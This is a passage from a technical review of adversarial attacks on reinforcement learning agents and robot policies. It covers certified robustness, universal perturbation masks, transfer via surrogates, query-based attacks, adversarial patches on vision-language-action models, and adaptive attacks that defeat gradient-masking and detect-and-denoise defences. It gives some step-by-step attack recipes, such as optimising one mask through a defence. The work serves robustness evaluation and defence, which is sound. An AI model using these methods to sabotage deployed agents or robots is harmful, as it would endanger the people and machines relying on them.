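| Pong, SA-DQN with smoothing only | −21.0 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| Freeway, S-DQN built on DQN | 34.0 | 31 | 29 | 28 |
| Freeway, S-DQN built on RADIAL-RL | 33.0 | 31 | 29 | 28 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN with smoothing only | 22.2 | 20 | 20 | 19 |

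These bounds apply to a percentile of the return, not its average. For the median, the bound at a perturbation budget of 0.005 per frame is roughly the fifth-lowest return in the 1,000 noisy episodes that Sun and colleagues ran. A much larger budget would require more episodes, because few returns in the sample are lower than that.

S-PPO applies smoothing to continuous actions. Even a tiny perturbation can change such an action slightly, so the certificate gives a range for the action rather than guaranteeing that it stays the same. The agent takes the median of the policy's outputs over noisy copies of the observation. If the perturbation is half as large as σ, the standard deviation of the noise, this median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the outputs over noisy copies of the clean observation. On Walker2d, S-PPO trained with the SA penalty had a return of 4,566 without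 an attack and a certified return of 4,420 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.01 per step.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAMP, a method that trains the agent to have a larger certified radius. CAMP adds a penalty when the best action's Q-value is too close to the runner-up's on noisy inputs. Because this penalty can inflate the Q-values, a second network learns the task normally and the agent imitates that network's choices. In one version of CartPole, CAMP doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, compared with ordinary training on noisy observations. The gains on Atari games were smaller, and training took about twice as long in most environments.

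In September 2026, Li and colleagues extended *ReCePS* to developers who care about bad episodes as well as the average. For a return G, they certify

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb E\left[e^{\beta G}\right],\qquad \beta<0$$

which is close to the average plus β/2 times the variance when β is near zero. Take an agent whose return in Pong is 21 half the time and −21 the other half. Its average is 0, but with β = −0.1 its score is −14.2, while an agent that always gets 0 scores 0. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained for the average, especially at larger budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again, because the policies became overcautious. Li and colleagues call this the first effort to improve certificates and not just compute them, but S-DQN and CAMP had already done so.

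### How large a constant mask is

An ℓ2 certificate charges a universal mask for every pixel and every frame. If the mask changes each of the 84×84 pixels by ε, its total length over T frames is

$$B=84\,\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$$

At ε = 0.01, this length is 0.84 for a single frame and about 26.6 for 1,000 frames. OSFW(U) masks come close to it, while the fainter UAP-S and UAP-O masks are shorter.

Kumar and colleagues do not state their pixel scale in the text. Wang and colleagues, who use the same certification method, work with pixels from 0 to 255 and divide their budgets by 255 for their plots. The table uses a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For CAMP, it lists the budgets at which the improvement was clearest, and we assume that the episodes are as long as those of Kumar and colleagues.

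| Episode | Frames | Total length of the mask at ε = 0.01 | Budgets in the certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-rally Pong, CAMP | about 100 | 8.4 | 0.04 to 0.25 |
| Freeway, CAMP | 250 | 13.3 | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Full Pong, S-DQN | 2,500 | 42 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

The mask is more than 30 times too large for the CAMP certificates and 168 times too large for the S-DQN certificate. The largest S-DQN budget allows a full-strength mask to change each pixel by only 0.00006, about one sixty-sixth of a grey level. The certified radius for a single action, 0.104, allows a larger change, but still only about a third of a grey level.

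Better training cannot close this gap. If an agent never loses in 10,000 noisy rounds of one-rally Pong, its true chance of winning is at least 99.97% with 95% confidence, which is 3.43 on the Φ⁻¹ scale. Policy smoothing then guarantees that it wins at least half its rounds up to B = 3.43σ, or 0.34 for σ = 0.1. Raising B to 8.4 would require a σ of about 2.4, which is more than twice the full range from black to white and too much fresh noise for anyone to play Pong.

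The gap is smaller for robots because they have fewer inputs. Walker2d has 17 inputs, so the S-PPO budget of 0.01 per step allows a constant shift of about 0.0024 in each input. The earlier robustness tests used 0.05, about 20 times as much.

A mask may fail to harm an agent even when the agent cannot be certified against it. S-DQN built on RADIAL-RL still averaged a return of 20.8 over five episodes of Pong under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Sun and colleagues had adapted this attack to the smoothing noise. The agent may be far more robust than anyone can prove, or a stronger attack may exist.

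A certificate for constant masks alone could avoid the cost of long episodes. The agent would draw one noise pattern at the start of each episode and add it to every frame. Under a mask δ, the sum of the noise and the mask is then one Gaussian pattern centred on δ, so the bound becomes

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

for an episode of any length. To guarantee half the rounds against a mask of length 0.84, an agent that never lost in 10,000 noisy rounds would need σ of about 0.25. That is still a lot of noise, but the agent could learn to cancel a constant pattern by comparing frames. This certificate would not cover an attacker who changes the mask during the episode, and none of these papers tries it.

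### Whether a certificate makes an agent secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certified radius is the distance from the input within which the decision stays the same. It does not show that the decision is right or that the input is clean. For example, an agent could choose a bad action on a masked Pong frame with a certified radius of 0.1, because the clean frame is 0.84 away, well outside that radius. An attacker with access to the radii can also use them to find where a small perturbation might work.

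A classifier that gives the same answer to every input would have a certificate everywhere and be wrong most of the time. Similarly, no perturbation can change the action of a Freeway agent that always moves forward.

This objection is strongest against certificates for single actions. A certificate for the return starts from how well the agent played in clean episodes, so bad decisions lower the bound. The Freeway agent that ignores the traffic would get a certificate for only about 21 points. Cullen and colleagues also accept that the decision will not change if the attacker stays within the certified budget. The guarantee therefore holds for a developer who can limit the attacker to that budget, for example because the perturbation has to pass through a sensor with known error limits.

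The guarantee still depends on the deployed agent adding the same noise as in the certification runs and on the environment behaving as it did then. It also holds only with the chosen statistical confidence, usually 95% or 99%. The certificate covers only perturbations within its budget and does not prevent larger ones, so none of the Atari guarantees in the table covers an attacker who can add a mask of ε = 0.01 or redraw part of the screen.

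## What the attacker knows about the victim's policy

If a defence has no certificate, a test covers only the masks the attacker could compute, which depend on what the attacker knew about the victim. The attacker who defeated Visual Foresight and SA-DQN had a complete copy of the victim's network. An outsider may have access only to the game, an online version of the agent, or a recording of its play.

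### A copy of the weights

Tekgul and Marchal's attacker gets the policy's weights by reading the victim's memory. According to Xiao and colleagues, attacks that use the weights give an upper bound on what weaker attackers could achieve.

*A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a universal attack at this level on an intrusion detector. The detector is a DQN agent trained to label network connections as benign or malicious from 76 features, such as packet counts. It labelled 99.78% of the test connections correctly. The attacker wants malicious connections to pass as benign but has to keep the features consistent. For example, packets per second must equal the number of packets divided by the duration. The attack therefore perturbs five features and recalculates eight others from them.

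With features scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.04, one perturbation computed from about 600 connections made the detector miss about 90% of malicious traffic. FGSM and its multi-step version, which compute a new perturbation for each connection, made it miss only about 40%, far from the worst case. A universal perturbation computed with FGSM's loss function also reached only about 40%, so the gain came from the new loss function, which rewards perturbations that dominate the network's output.

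This experiment provides little evidence about agents that have to plan. The training procedure draws each next connection at random, so the detector's decisions don't affect its next input, and the discount factor of 0.001 makes later rewards almost irrelevant. This makes the task close to ordinary classification. Zhang and colleagues also tested only an attacker who had the detector's weights.

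### The training environment only

An attacker without the victim's weights may still be able to run the same game. They can then train their own agent as a surrogate, compute a perturbation from its gradients, and add it to the victim's observations. This works if both agents react to the same features of the screen. It was not obvious that they would, because agents with different starting weights also train on different episodes.

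Huang and colleagues tested whether FGSM attacks transfer between agents. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents, kept up to three of the best, and attacked each one using the others as surrogates. The attacker knew everything about the victim's training except its random starting weights. In a harder version, the surrogate was trained with a different algorithm.

The attack lost some of its effect when the surrogate was trained with the same algorithm as the victim, and more when it was trained with a different one. Even then, the return fell significantly in most games, especially at larger budgets. Attacks that changed a few pixels by a large amount were nearly as effective across algorithms as when they used the victim's own weights, possibly because they change what appears to be in the scene. For example, a fake ball in Pong could mislead any agent that has learned to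 follow the ball.

In the 2022 version of their paper, Xiao and colleagues report results for attackers with several levels of access. They attacked DQN agents in Pong, Enduro and the driving simulator TORCS, and two simulated robots trained with DDPG, a method for continuous actions. The table gives returns over the first 500 frames. The last two columns are for an attacker who can query the victim.

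| Task and ε | No attack | FGSM, victim's weights | FGSM, surrogate | New perturbation per frame, from queries | Universal mask, from queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS, 0.05 | 571 | 6 | 45 | 12 | 29 |
| Pong, 0.01 | 6 | −14 | −14 | −13 | −9 |
| Enduro, 0.01 | 43 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.005 | 8,257 | 3,448 | 2,150 | 6,174 | 8,264 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.01 | 8,257 | 980 | 1,022 | 1,274 | 1,498 |
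| Hopper, 0.01 | 3,061 | 1,687 | 1,694 | 1,711 | 1,719 |

The surrogate attack was nearly as effective as the attack that used the victim's weights. In TORCS, for example, it removed 92% of the return, compared with 99%. But the surrogate attacker knew the victim's training algorithm and used the same one, which is the easier of Huang and colleagues' two versions. The attacks may also differ more in Pong than the result shows, because an agent can lose only a limited number of rallies in 500 frames.

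On HalfCheetah at ε = 0.005, attacking with a surrogate did more damage than attacking with the victim's own gradients. An attacker who has the victim's weights can also train a surrogate, so having the weights cannot leave the attacker worse off. FGSM with the weights was not the best attack available, and a developer who tested only that attack would have overestimated the agent's robustness.

### FLARE and masks that work on only one agent

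The surrogate attacks in the table compute a new perturbation for every frame. A universal mask has to work in many states of an agent the attacker has never examined, which is a harder requirement. FLARE, the fingerprinting method of Tekgul and Asokan, shows that a mask can work in many states of one agent but fail on another that the attacker has not examined.

An owner who uses a mask to recognise stolen copies needs one that fools the original agent but not agents that other people trained themselves. Let π_V be the original, π_i an independently trained agent, and a_V and a_i the actions they choose in a clean state s. FLARE looks for a mask r that makes this expression large:

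$$-\log\pi_V(a_V\mid s+r)+\mathbb 1[a_V=a_i]\,\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s+r)$$

The first term grows as the original agent moves away from its usual action. The second is highest when the independent agent keeps to its usual action, and it counts only in states where the two agents normally choose the same action. FLARE averages the gradient of this expression over randomly chosen states and several independent agents.

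Tekgul and Asokan trained six original agents, using DQN, A2C and PPO on Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, and thirty independent agents. They used ten masks per original, with ε = 0.05. To compare two agents, they measured action agreement, the share of masked states in which both choose the same action. Agreement was close to 1 for exact copies in most cases, while the averages for independent agents stayed below 0.5. A majority vote over the ten masks never misclassified an independent agent as a copy, though agreement occasionally passed 0.5 on one or two masks.

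These masks were selected because they did not transfer, so they do not show how an ordinary mask behaves. Tekgul and Asokan came closer to showing this in a second experiment, where they left out the second term and the check for transfer, and tested the masks on other agents trained with the same algorithm. At ε = 0.05, average agreement in Pong was 0.01 for DQN, 0.32 for A2C and 0.56 for PPO. For the two DQN agents whose play was most alike, it was 0.37. So a mask that is universal across one agent's states is not necessarily universal across agents, and PPO agents seem to share more weaknesses than DQN agents do.

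A mask can harm both agents even when their agreement is low. For example, if it makes one Pong agent move up and another stand still when both should move down, they disagree but both lose the point. Tekgul and Asokan did not report how much return the independent agents lost. No published study appears to have measured this for universal masks transferred between independently trained reinforcement learning agents.

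Tekgul and Asokan continued training stolen Pong agents for 200 episodes. Under FLARE masks, the agents' agreement with the originals was still 0.94 for A2C, 0.90 for DQN and 0.88 for PPO. An attacker with an old copy of the weights may therefore still be able to attack an updated agent.

Whether a mask still works after the victim is retrained can depend on how the mask was made. Tekgul and Asokan repeated the test with masks from the DeepFool-based algorithm that Tekgul and Marchal had used, on states where the original and retrained agents normally agreed. For DQN, agreement was 0.12 with these masks, compared with 0.92 with FLARE's. They explain that DeepFool stops just past the point where the action flips, so a small change in the network can undo the flip, while FLARE uses the full budget. An evaluator who finds that a DeepFool-based mask no longer works after retraining should therefore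 try a full-strength mask before concluding that retraining helped.

### Queries to the policy

An attacker who can send inputs to the victim and read its Q-values or action probabilities doesn't need a surrogate. They can estimate the gradient of a loss L by nudging one pixel at a time. With e_j standing for a change to pixel j alone and h for a small step,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}\approx\frac{L(s+h\,e_j)-L(s-h\,e_j)}{2h}$$

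Estimating a gradient this way takes two queries per pixel, or 14,112 for one 84×84 frame. The Pong DQN agent needed about 0.4 milliseconds per decision, so one gradient would take almost six seconds, far too long for a running game.

A universal mask removes this problem because the attacker makes the queries only once. Xiao and colleagues also reduce the number of queries by starting with randomly chosen pixels, keeping those with large gradients, and then examining their neighbours, since large gradients tend to cluster. In TORCS, 100 rounds of this search took about 5,900 queries per frame. They computed the mask from 12 of the first 60 frames, so it took about 71,000 queries in total. Estimating a full gradient for each of 500 frames would take seven million queries.

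The resulting mask reduced the TORCS agent's return from 571 to 29. A mask computed from exact gradients over all 60 frames reduced it to 23, so having only query access weakened the attack very little. Using fewer queries weakened it much more. With about 3,500 queries per frame, the agent still had a return of 334. A defence that works against an attacker who makes few queries may therefore fail against one who makes somewhat more.

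The mask was less reliable in other tasks. In Enduro, the agent's return was 11 under the mask, compared with 2 under perturbations computed from queries at every frame. On HalfCheetah, the mask had no effect at ε = 0.005 but was almost as damaging as the other attacks at 0.01.

Xiao and colleagues also placed a printed patch in view of a small wheeled robot with a camera. With the patch directly in front, the attack succeeded from 55% of viewing angles when they had made the patch using the weights of the robot's policy, and from 50% when they had used only queries. In four other positions, the rates were 33% to 48% with the weights and 29% to 38% with queries. Unlike a mask, a patch covers only a small area but can change the pixels there by any amount, so its strength can't be expressed as a value of ε.

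Query access is a strong assumption. An agent in the middle of a game makes only one decision per frame, so the attacker needs a version they can query separately, such as software sold to customers or an online service. They also need numerical outputs. If the victim outputs only its chosen action, nudging one pixel will almost never change that action, so the estimated gradient will be zero.

### Recorded behaviour and public models

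Instead of estimating gradients, the attacker can train a surrogate to imitate the victim. In the 2019 version of their paper, Xiao and colleagues collected observations s together with the victim's Q-values q, and trained the surrogate π̂ to minimise

$$\sum_{s}\sum_a p(a\mid s)\log\frac{p(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad p(\cdot\mid s)=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{q(s,\cdot)}{\tau}\right)$$

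A small τ exaggerates the differences between Q-values, so the surrogate's training puts more weight on matching the victim's preferred action. In TORCS, FGSM did more damage when computed on this surrogate than on an independently trained one, even when the surrogate's network had a different structure from the victim's.

Someone who has only watched the victim doesn't know its Q-values. They can record its actions and train the surrogate to predict them, but one action per frame reveals much less about the alternatives than Q-values would. Tekgul and Asokan tried to copy their agents with a published imitation attack, but none of the copies played well. In the paper describing that attack, perturbations transferred from an imitator to the victim if both used the same training algorithm. FLARE does not establish whether such an imitator shares the victim's weaknesses as fully as a fine-tuned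 copy does.

The best figures for universal masks and surrogates come from robot-arm policies trained by imitation. Kalra and colleagues computed masks with ε = 0.0625 and tested them at three levels of access. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot completed its task. The robot raises a cube in Lift, moves a can to a bin in Can, and fits a nut onto a rod in Square. Vanilla BC is a plain network that copies the demonstrated action, Diffusion Policy produces actions by removing noise step by step, and VQ-BET is a transformer that selects from learned action codes. The last column gives the range across masks from four other algorithms.

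| Task and policy | No attack | Random mask | Victim's weights | Same algorithm, other weights | Other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, Vanilla BC | 97 | 100 | 7 | 77 | 93–100 |
| Lift, Diffusion Policy | 100 | 100 | 47 | 97 | 99–100 |
| Lift, VQ-BET | 100 | 100 | 41 | 100 | 99–100 |
| Can, Vanilla BC | 76 | 72 | 0 | 2 | 1–47 |
| Can, Diffusion Policy | 97 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 31–88 |
| Can, VQ-BET | 97 | 93 | 1 | 30 | 50–91 |
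| Square, Vanilla BC | 50 | 64 | 0 | 7 | 4–63 |
| Square, Diffusion Policy | 96 | 96 | 1 | 12 | 87–93 |
| Square, VQ-BET | 59 | 68 | 2 | 10 | 22–47 |

How much an attack weakens without the victim's weights depends on the task. In Lift, masks computed on a surrogate did little harm to these three policies, even when the surrogate used the victim's algorithm. In Can and Square, masks from a surrogate with the same algorithm kept most of their effect. Kalra and colleagues attribute the difference to Lift's larger margin for error. The choice of surrogate also matters. In Square, masks computed on Diffusion Policy cut Vanilla BC's success rate to 4%, whereas masks from the other algorithms barely affected Diffusion Policy.

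Kalra and colleagues report that transferred masks reduced success in Lift by up to 88%. That figure comes from a recurrent policy, LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95% to 11%. A random mask already lowered it to 41%, so much of the drop reflects that policy's fragility rather than a weakness it shares with the other policies. The attacker also had more help than an outsider would. All the policies use the same type of image encoder, and Kalra and colleagues computed the masks on public demonstrations of each task, which are probably what the victims learned from.

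Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. Developers often adapt them from a model with public weights, so an attacker may be able to download a model closely related to the victim. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use one vision-language-action model as a surrogate to compute a single patch meant to work on others. They design the patch to change the features that the surrogate's image encoder extracts, rather than to cause a particular action.

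Their argument for transfer is that different models' features are related almost linearly. If z is the surrogate's feature vector, g the victim's, and A the matrix that best converts one into the other, then a patch that shifts z by Δz shifts g by Δg, where

$$\|\Delta g\|_2\ge\sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2-\varepsilon_E$$

Here σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any vector, and ε_E bounds the part of the shift that the linear relation misses. The linear relation explained about 65% of the measured variation in the victim's features, so ε_E may be large. The bound is also uninformative if σ_min(A) is close to zero, and it guarantees only that the victim's features move, which may not be enough to make the robot fail.

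Lu and colleagues add a step to make the patch less specific to the surrogate. For each training image, they compute a small extra perturbation that weakens the patch's effect, then optimise the patch to work despite it. They report that the patches transferred consistently between models, tasks and viewpoints, both in simulation and on physical robots.

Like the cloned policies, most of these models learned from human demonstrations. Their results therefore show what is possible for neural networks that control robots, but not how much of its effect a mask would keep when transferred from one agent trained by reinforcement learning to another. A patch can also greatly change the area it covers, so it may transfer where a faint mask would not.

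### The start of a single run

An attacker may know the policy well but have seen little of the task. OSFW works in this situation because it computes its pattern from the first frames of an episode. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies patches in the same situation. The attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run, computes one patch, and leaves it in place for the rest of the run.

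The method places the patch where the model's attention to the instruction is strongest. It then optimises the patch to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the robot's path sharply. The table gives the percentage of failed runs in four groups of simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs per group.

| Task group | Longest run, in steps | 10 frames seen | 20 | 30 | 40 |
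|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 33 | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| Object | 280 | 83 | 86 | 91 | 90 |
| Goal | 300 | 47 | 60 | 73 | 72 |
| Long | 520 | 71 | 74 | 87 | 89 |

Hiding most of a run from the attacker is weak protection. In most groups, the attack gained little from seeing more than 30 frames. In the longest tasks, a patch made from 40 frames, less than 8% of the maximum run length, made 89% of the runs fail.

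To compute the patch, the attacker needs the model's attention maps and gradients, so the results don't apply to someone who has only filmed the robot for a few seconds. An evaluator should state separately how much the attacker knew about the policy and how many frames they had seen.

### What each level allows an evaluator to claim

An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, including training a surrogate or ignoring the weights and sending queries. For the best attack at each level, the victim's return therefore satisfies

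$$J_{\text{weights}}\le J_{\text{queries}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{weights}}\le J_{\text{surrogate}}$$

A defence that fails against a weaker attacker also fails against attackers who know more about the policy, but surviving the weaker attacker doesn't show that it is robust to the stronger ones. In measured returns, an attack that uses the policy's weights can do less damage than a weaker attack, as on HalfCheetah, and then the attack that uses the weights needs improvement.

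| The attacker has | Way to get a perturbation | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Exact gradients | The agent withstands these attacks even if its weights leak |
| The training environment | A surrogate trained from scratch | The agent withstands masks from the kinds of surrogate tried |
| Queries | Estimated gradients or an imitator | The agent withstands attacks with this many queries and these outputs |
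| Recorded behaviour | An imitator trained on actions | The agent withstands imitators trained on this much data |
| The start of one run | Any of these, computed on few frames | The agent withstands masks computed from a stretch this short |

Keeping the weights secret makes attacks harder. In Lift, Vanilla BC, which has no defence, succeeded 7% of the time when the attacker had its weights and 77% of the time when the attacker had only a surrogate trained with the same algorithm. If a developer had added a useless filter and tested it only with transferred masks, the filter would have appeared to save most of the robot's attempts. To measure what a defence adds, the evaluator also has to run an undefended agent against an attacker with the same access.

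Secrecy is also easy to lose. Someone can steal the weights, the developer may release them or build on a public model, and an attacker who can query the product can learn much of the same information. A little further training after a leak may not help, since FLARE's masks still worked on fine-tuned copies. A developer can reasonably report results against weaker attackers to describe a particular deployment, but the strength of the defence itself is the return the agent still earns when the attacker has the weights.

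## What the attacker knows about the defence

If a developer puts a cleaner T in front of the policy π, the agent acts on π(T(o)). An attacker who knows every weight of π but computes the mask on π alone therefore ignores how T changes the observation o. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises the perturbation against the policy and the defence together, within the same perturbation budget. Most of the evidence that adapting to the defence matters comes from image classifiers.

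### Gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018) re-tested nine defences from one machine learning conference whose designers had claimed, without proof, that they would withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking, which leaves the harmful inputs in place but makes the gradient useless for finding them. Adaptive attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under the designers' own threat models.

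The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack for four of them.

| Image defence | Why the gradient is useless | Designers' attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | The output changes in jumps | 50% | 0% |
| Transformations such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | Jumps and randomness | over 60% | 0% |
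| Random resizing and padding | Every run uses a new random draw | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to find a more likely image nearby | Many network evaluations in a row | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for them.

Rounding, one of the simplest cleaners for agents, masks gradients too. Moving a pixel from 0.495 to 0.496 changes nothing after rounding to 4 bits, so the exact gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the real cleaner forwards but treating it as if it did nothing when they compute the gradient:

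$$\nabla_o L\left(\pi(T(o))\right)\approx\nabla_x L\left(\pi(x)\right)\Big|_{x=T(o)}$$

The attacker computes the gradient at the rounded image and uses it to move the original pixel. After a few steps, the pixel can pass 0.5 and round to the next grey level. This works because a cleaner's output is close to its input. For other operations that block the gradient, the attacker needs a smooth function that approximates them.

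The diffusion cleaners DMBP and DP-DQN combine randomness with many network evaluations in a row, so PixelDefend is the closest precedent for them. They may not fail the same way, but their good results against noise computed for the policy alone are weak evidence of robustness, because PixelDefend also looked good until it was tested with an attack on the cleaner and classifier together.

### Signs of a weak attack

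Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the weights does more damage than one with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.
- Random search finds harmful inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does no more damage.

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its designers' attack, which used the defended network's weights, but 67% under perturbations transferred from another network. When a transferred attack is more effective than one that uses the weights, the defence may be masking its gradients. An adaptive attack later reduced accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training without the encoding.

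Some of these signs have appeared in tests on agents. When Tekgul and Marchal doubled the budget of UAP-S against Visual Foresight in Pong, the agent's return rose from 0.7 to 9.4. The attack may have used accurate gradients, but of the undefended network, so a tester can tell from these signs that an attack is weak but not why.

Passing all five checks does not prove robustness either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They argue that it misses some cases of gradient masking, and are particularly concerned with defences that add random noise inside the network.

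### Why adaptive tests also fail

By 2020, almost every new image defence came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to break all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, although nearly all had passed such a test. The earlier tests had missed the weaknesses because of poor settings, unsuitable loss functions or attacks copied from work on a different defence.

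In one case, a group of networks trained to differ from each other kept 48% accuracy under PGD with ten steps of ε/10. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, increasing the steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack from new starting points reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack then reduced it to zero. Ten steps of ε/10 is also the default in RoAd-RL, the library for testing agents, so a good score with the default settings may mean only that the attack stopped too early.

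Another defence, for speech recognition, resembles the detectors that use an agent's history. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and raises an alarm if the result differs from the start of the full transcript. Its designers tried three adaptive attacks, which sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign of an error in the test, since an attacker with no limit can replace the entire recording.

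Their own attack made both the full recording and its first part produce the attacker's chosen text. Because the defence could choose the length of the first part at random, they optimised for three lengths at once. The attack always succeeded, and the typical distortion it needed rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

One of their main recommendations is to use a consistent loss function, in which a higher loss always means a stronger attack. Otherwise even a perfect optimiser can produce a useless perturbation. They also advise attacking the whole defence with as few extra loss terms as possible, and conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A fixed library of attacks is useful for finding failures, but it therefore cannot replace an attack designed for the particular defence.

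In reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a threat model for SHIFT that gives the attacker access to all deployed defences.

### Computing one mask through the defence

For a universal attack, the attacker looks for a single mask r that works when every frame passes through the defence:

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb E\left[\sum_t \ell\left(\pi(z_t),a_t^*\right)-\lambda\sum_t\max(0,\,d_t-\tau)\right]$$

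$$z_t=T_\xi(o_1+r,\dots,o_t+r)$$

Here z_t is the cleaned observation, ξ stands for the defence's random choices, and a*_t is the action the agent would take without an attack. The loss ℓ is large when the agent is unlikely to take that action. The second sum penalises the attacker, with weight λ, whenever the detector's score d_t exceeds its alarm threshold τ. The penalty is zero below the threshold, so the attacker gains nothing by lowering the score further.

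The penalty makes sense if an alarm ends the attack, as it does when AD3 suspends the game. When Visual Foresight detects an attack, it only replaces the current frame. The attacker can treat that replacement as part of T and drop the penalty, because an alarm may not prevent a bad action. The loss is still an imperfect guide to how much the attack hurts the agent, since a changed action may do no harm. The attacker should therefore compute several masks and choose the one that gives the lowest return in actual play.

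**Random defences.** If the defence adds random noise, the gradient for one noise pattern may lead to a mask that fails on the next. The attacker therefore averages over n draws:

$$\nabla_r\,\mathbb E_\xi\left[L(r,\xi)\right]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_r L(r,\xi_i)$$

Athalye and colleagues used ten random draws per step against a network that switched off neurons at random, and reduced its accuracy to zero at ε = 0.031. The draws have to be new each time. The designers of random resizing and padding optimised their strongest attack for a small fixed set of patterns, so it overfitted to them. A universal attacker already averages over many states and can use a new draw for each one, so the extra averaging adds little computation.

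**Defences with memory.** A mask that appears in every frame reaches the defence through the current frame and all the remembered ones. If the defence uses the last m frames as well as the current one, and x_t = o_t + r, the gradient for fixed frames and actions is

$$\nabla_r L_t=\sum_{j=0}^{m}\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial x_{t-j}}$$

An attacker who adds the mask only to the current frame during training keeps only the j = 0 term and can completely misjudge the mask's effect. For example, if the cleaner subtracts the previous frame from the current one and the previous frame is clean, the mask shifts the result by r and may look very effective. In the game, both frames contain the mask, so it cancels.

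With Visual Foresight, the same mistake could make an attack look too weak, because the attacker would miss the damage that masked frames do to the prediction. Masking a recorded clean episode throughout is still not enough. The mask changes the agent's actions, and with them the later frames and whatever the defence remembers. The attacker therefore needs to alternate between playing and optimising:

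1. Start with a mask computed for the undefended policy.
2. Run the defended agent for full episodes with the mask on every frame, and record the frames and actions.
3. Update the mask using gradients through the whole defence, with new random draws, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat the previous two steps, then choose the mask with the lowest return, including the original one among the candidates.

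Testing the chosen mask in new episodes removes the advantage of a lucky sample. No published study appears to have computed a universal mask for a reinforcement learning agent in this way.

### How detect-and-denoise works

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed example of testing an agent against an attacker who knows the defence. The defence leaves the policy unchanged and adds two autoencoders, which process sequences of observations and sample random numbers each time they run.

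The detector learns to rebuild observations from clean play. It raises an alarm when the observation x_t that arrives differs too much from the rebuilt version det(x_t):

$$\left\|x_t-\det(x_t)\right\|_\infty>C$$

The denoiser learns to turn perturbed observations into the clean originals. The agent acts on the denoised version den(x_t) when there is an alarm, and on x_t otherwise. To train the denoiser, Xiong and colleagues perturbed recorded observations instead of attacking a running robot. Such an attack could damage a physical machine.

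They tested the defence on five simulated robots controlled by PPO or TD3, an algorithm that learns both a Q-function and a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. They used four per-state attacks:

- The **opposite attack** pushes the action as far as possible from the agent's normal choice.
- The **Q-function attack** looks for the perturbation that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state.
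- The **optimal attack** uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2021.
- The **enchanting attack** plans a sequence of harmful actions and perturbs the observation so that the agent takes the first one. It makes a new plan at every step.

The denoiser's training data included only the opposite and Q-function attacks. To use fewer perturbations, the attacker acted only when the agent's estimate of its future return was low.

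Without an attack, agents using the defence kept 91% to 100% of their original return. The defence raised returns in all 40 combinations of agent and attack when the attacker did not know about it. For example, the opposite attack reduced the TD3 agent's return on HalfCheetah to 1,770 without the defence, but only to 8,946 with it.

Xiong and colleagues describe these results as comparable to ATLA's. Under attack, their defence had a higher average return than ATLA for six of the ten agents, and a higher worst return for five. But the ATLA agents were trained with PPO, and the five defended PPO agents had a higher average than them in only two cases and a higher worst return in one. The attackers also had different knowledge of the defence. ATLA's defence is part of the policy, so an attacker with the policy's weights takes it into account, whereas the attacker in Xiong and colleagues' tests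 ignored the detector and denoiser.

### The adaptive test and its rising returns

Xiong and colleagues then repeated the four attacks with an attacker who knew about both networks. Returns fell in only 16 of the 40 combinations, rose in 23 and didn't change in one. The largest drop was 28%, for the TD3 agent on Ant under the opposite attack, and the largest rise was 63%, for the TD3 agent on Hopper.

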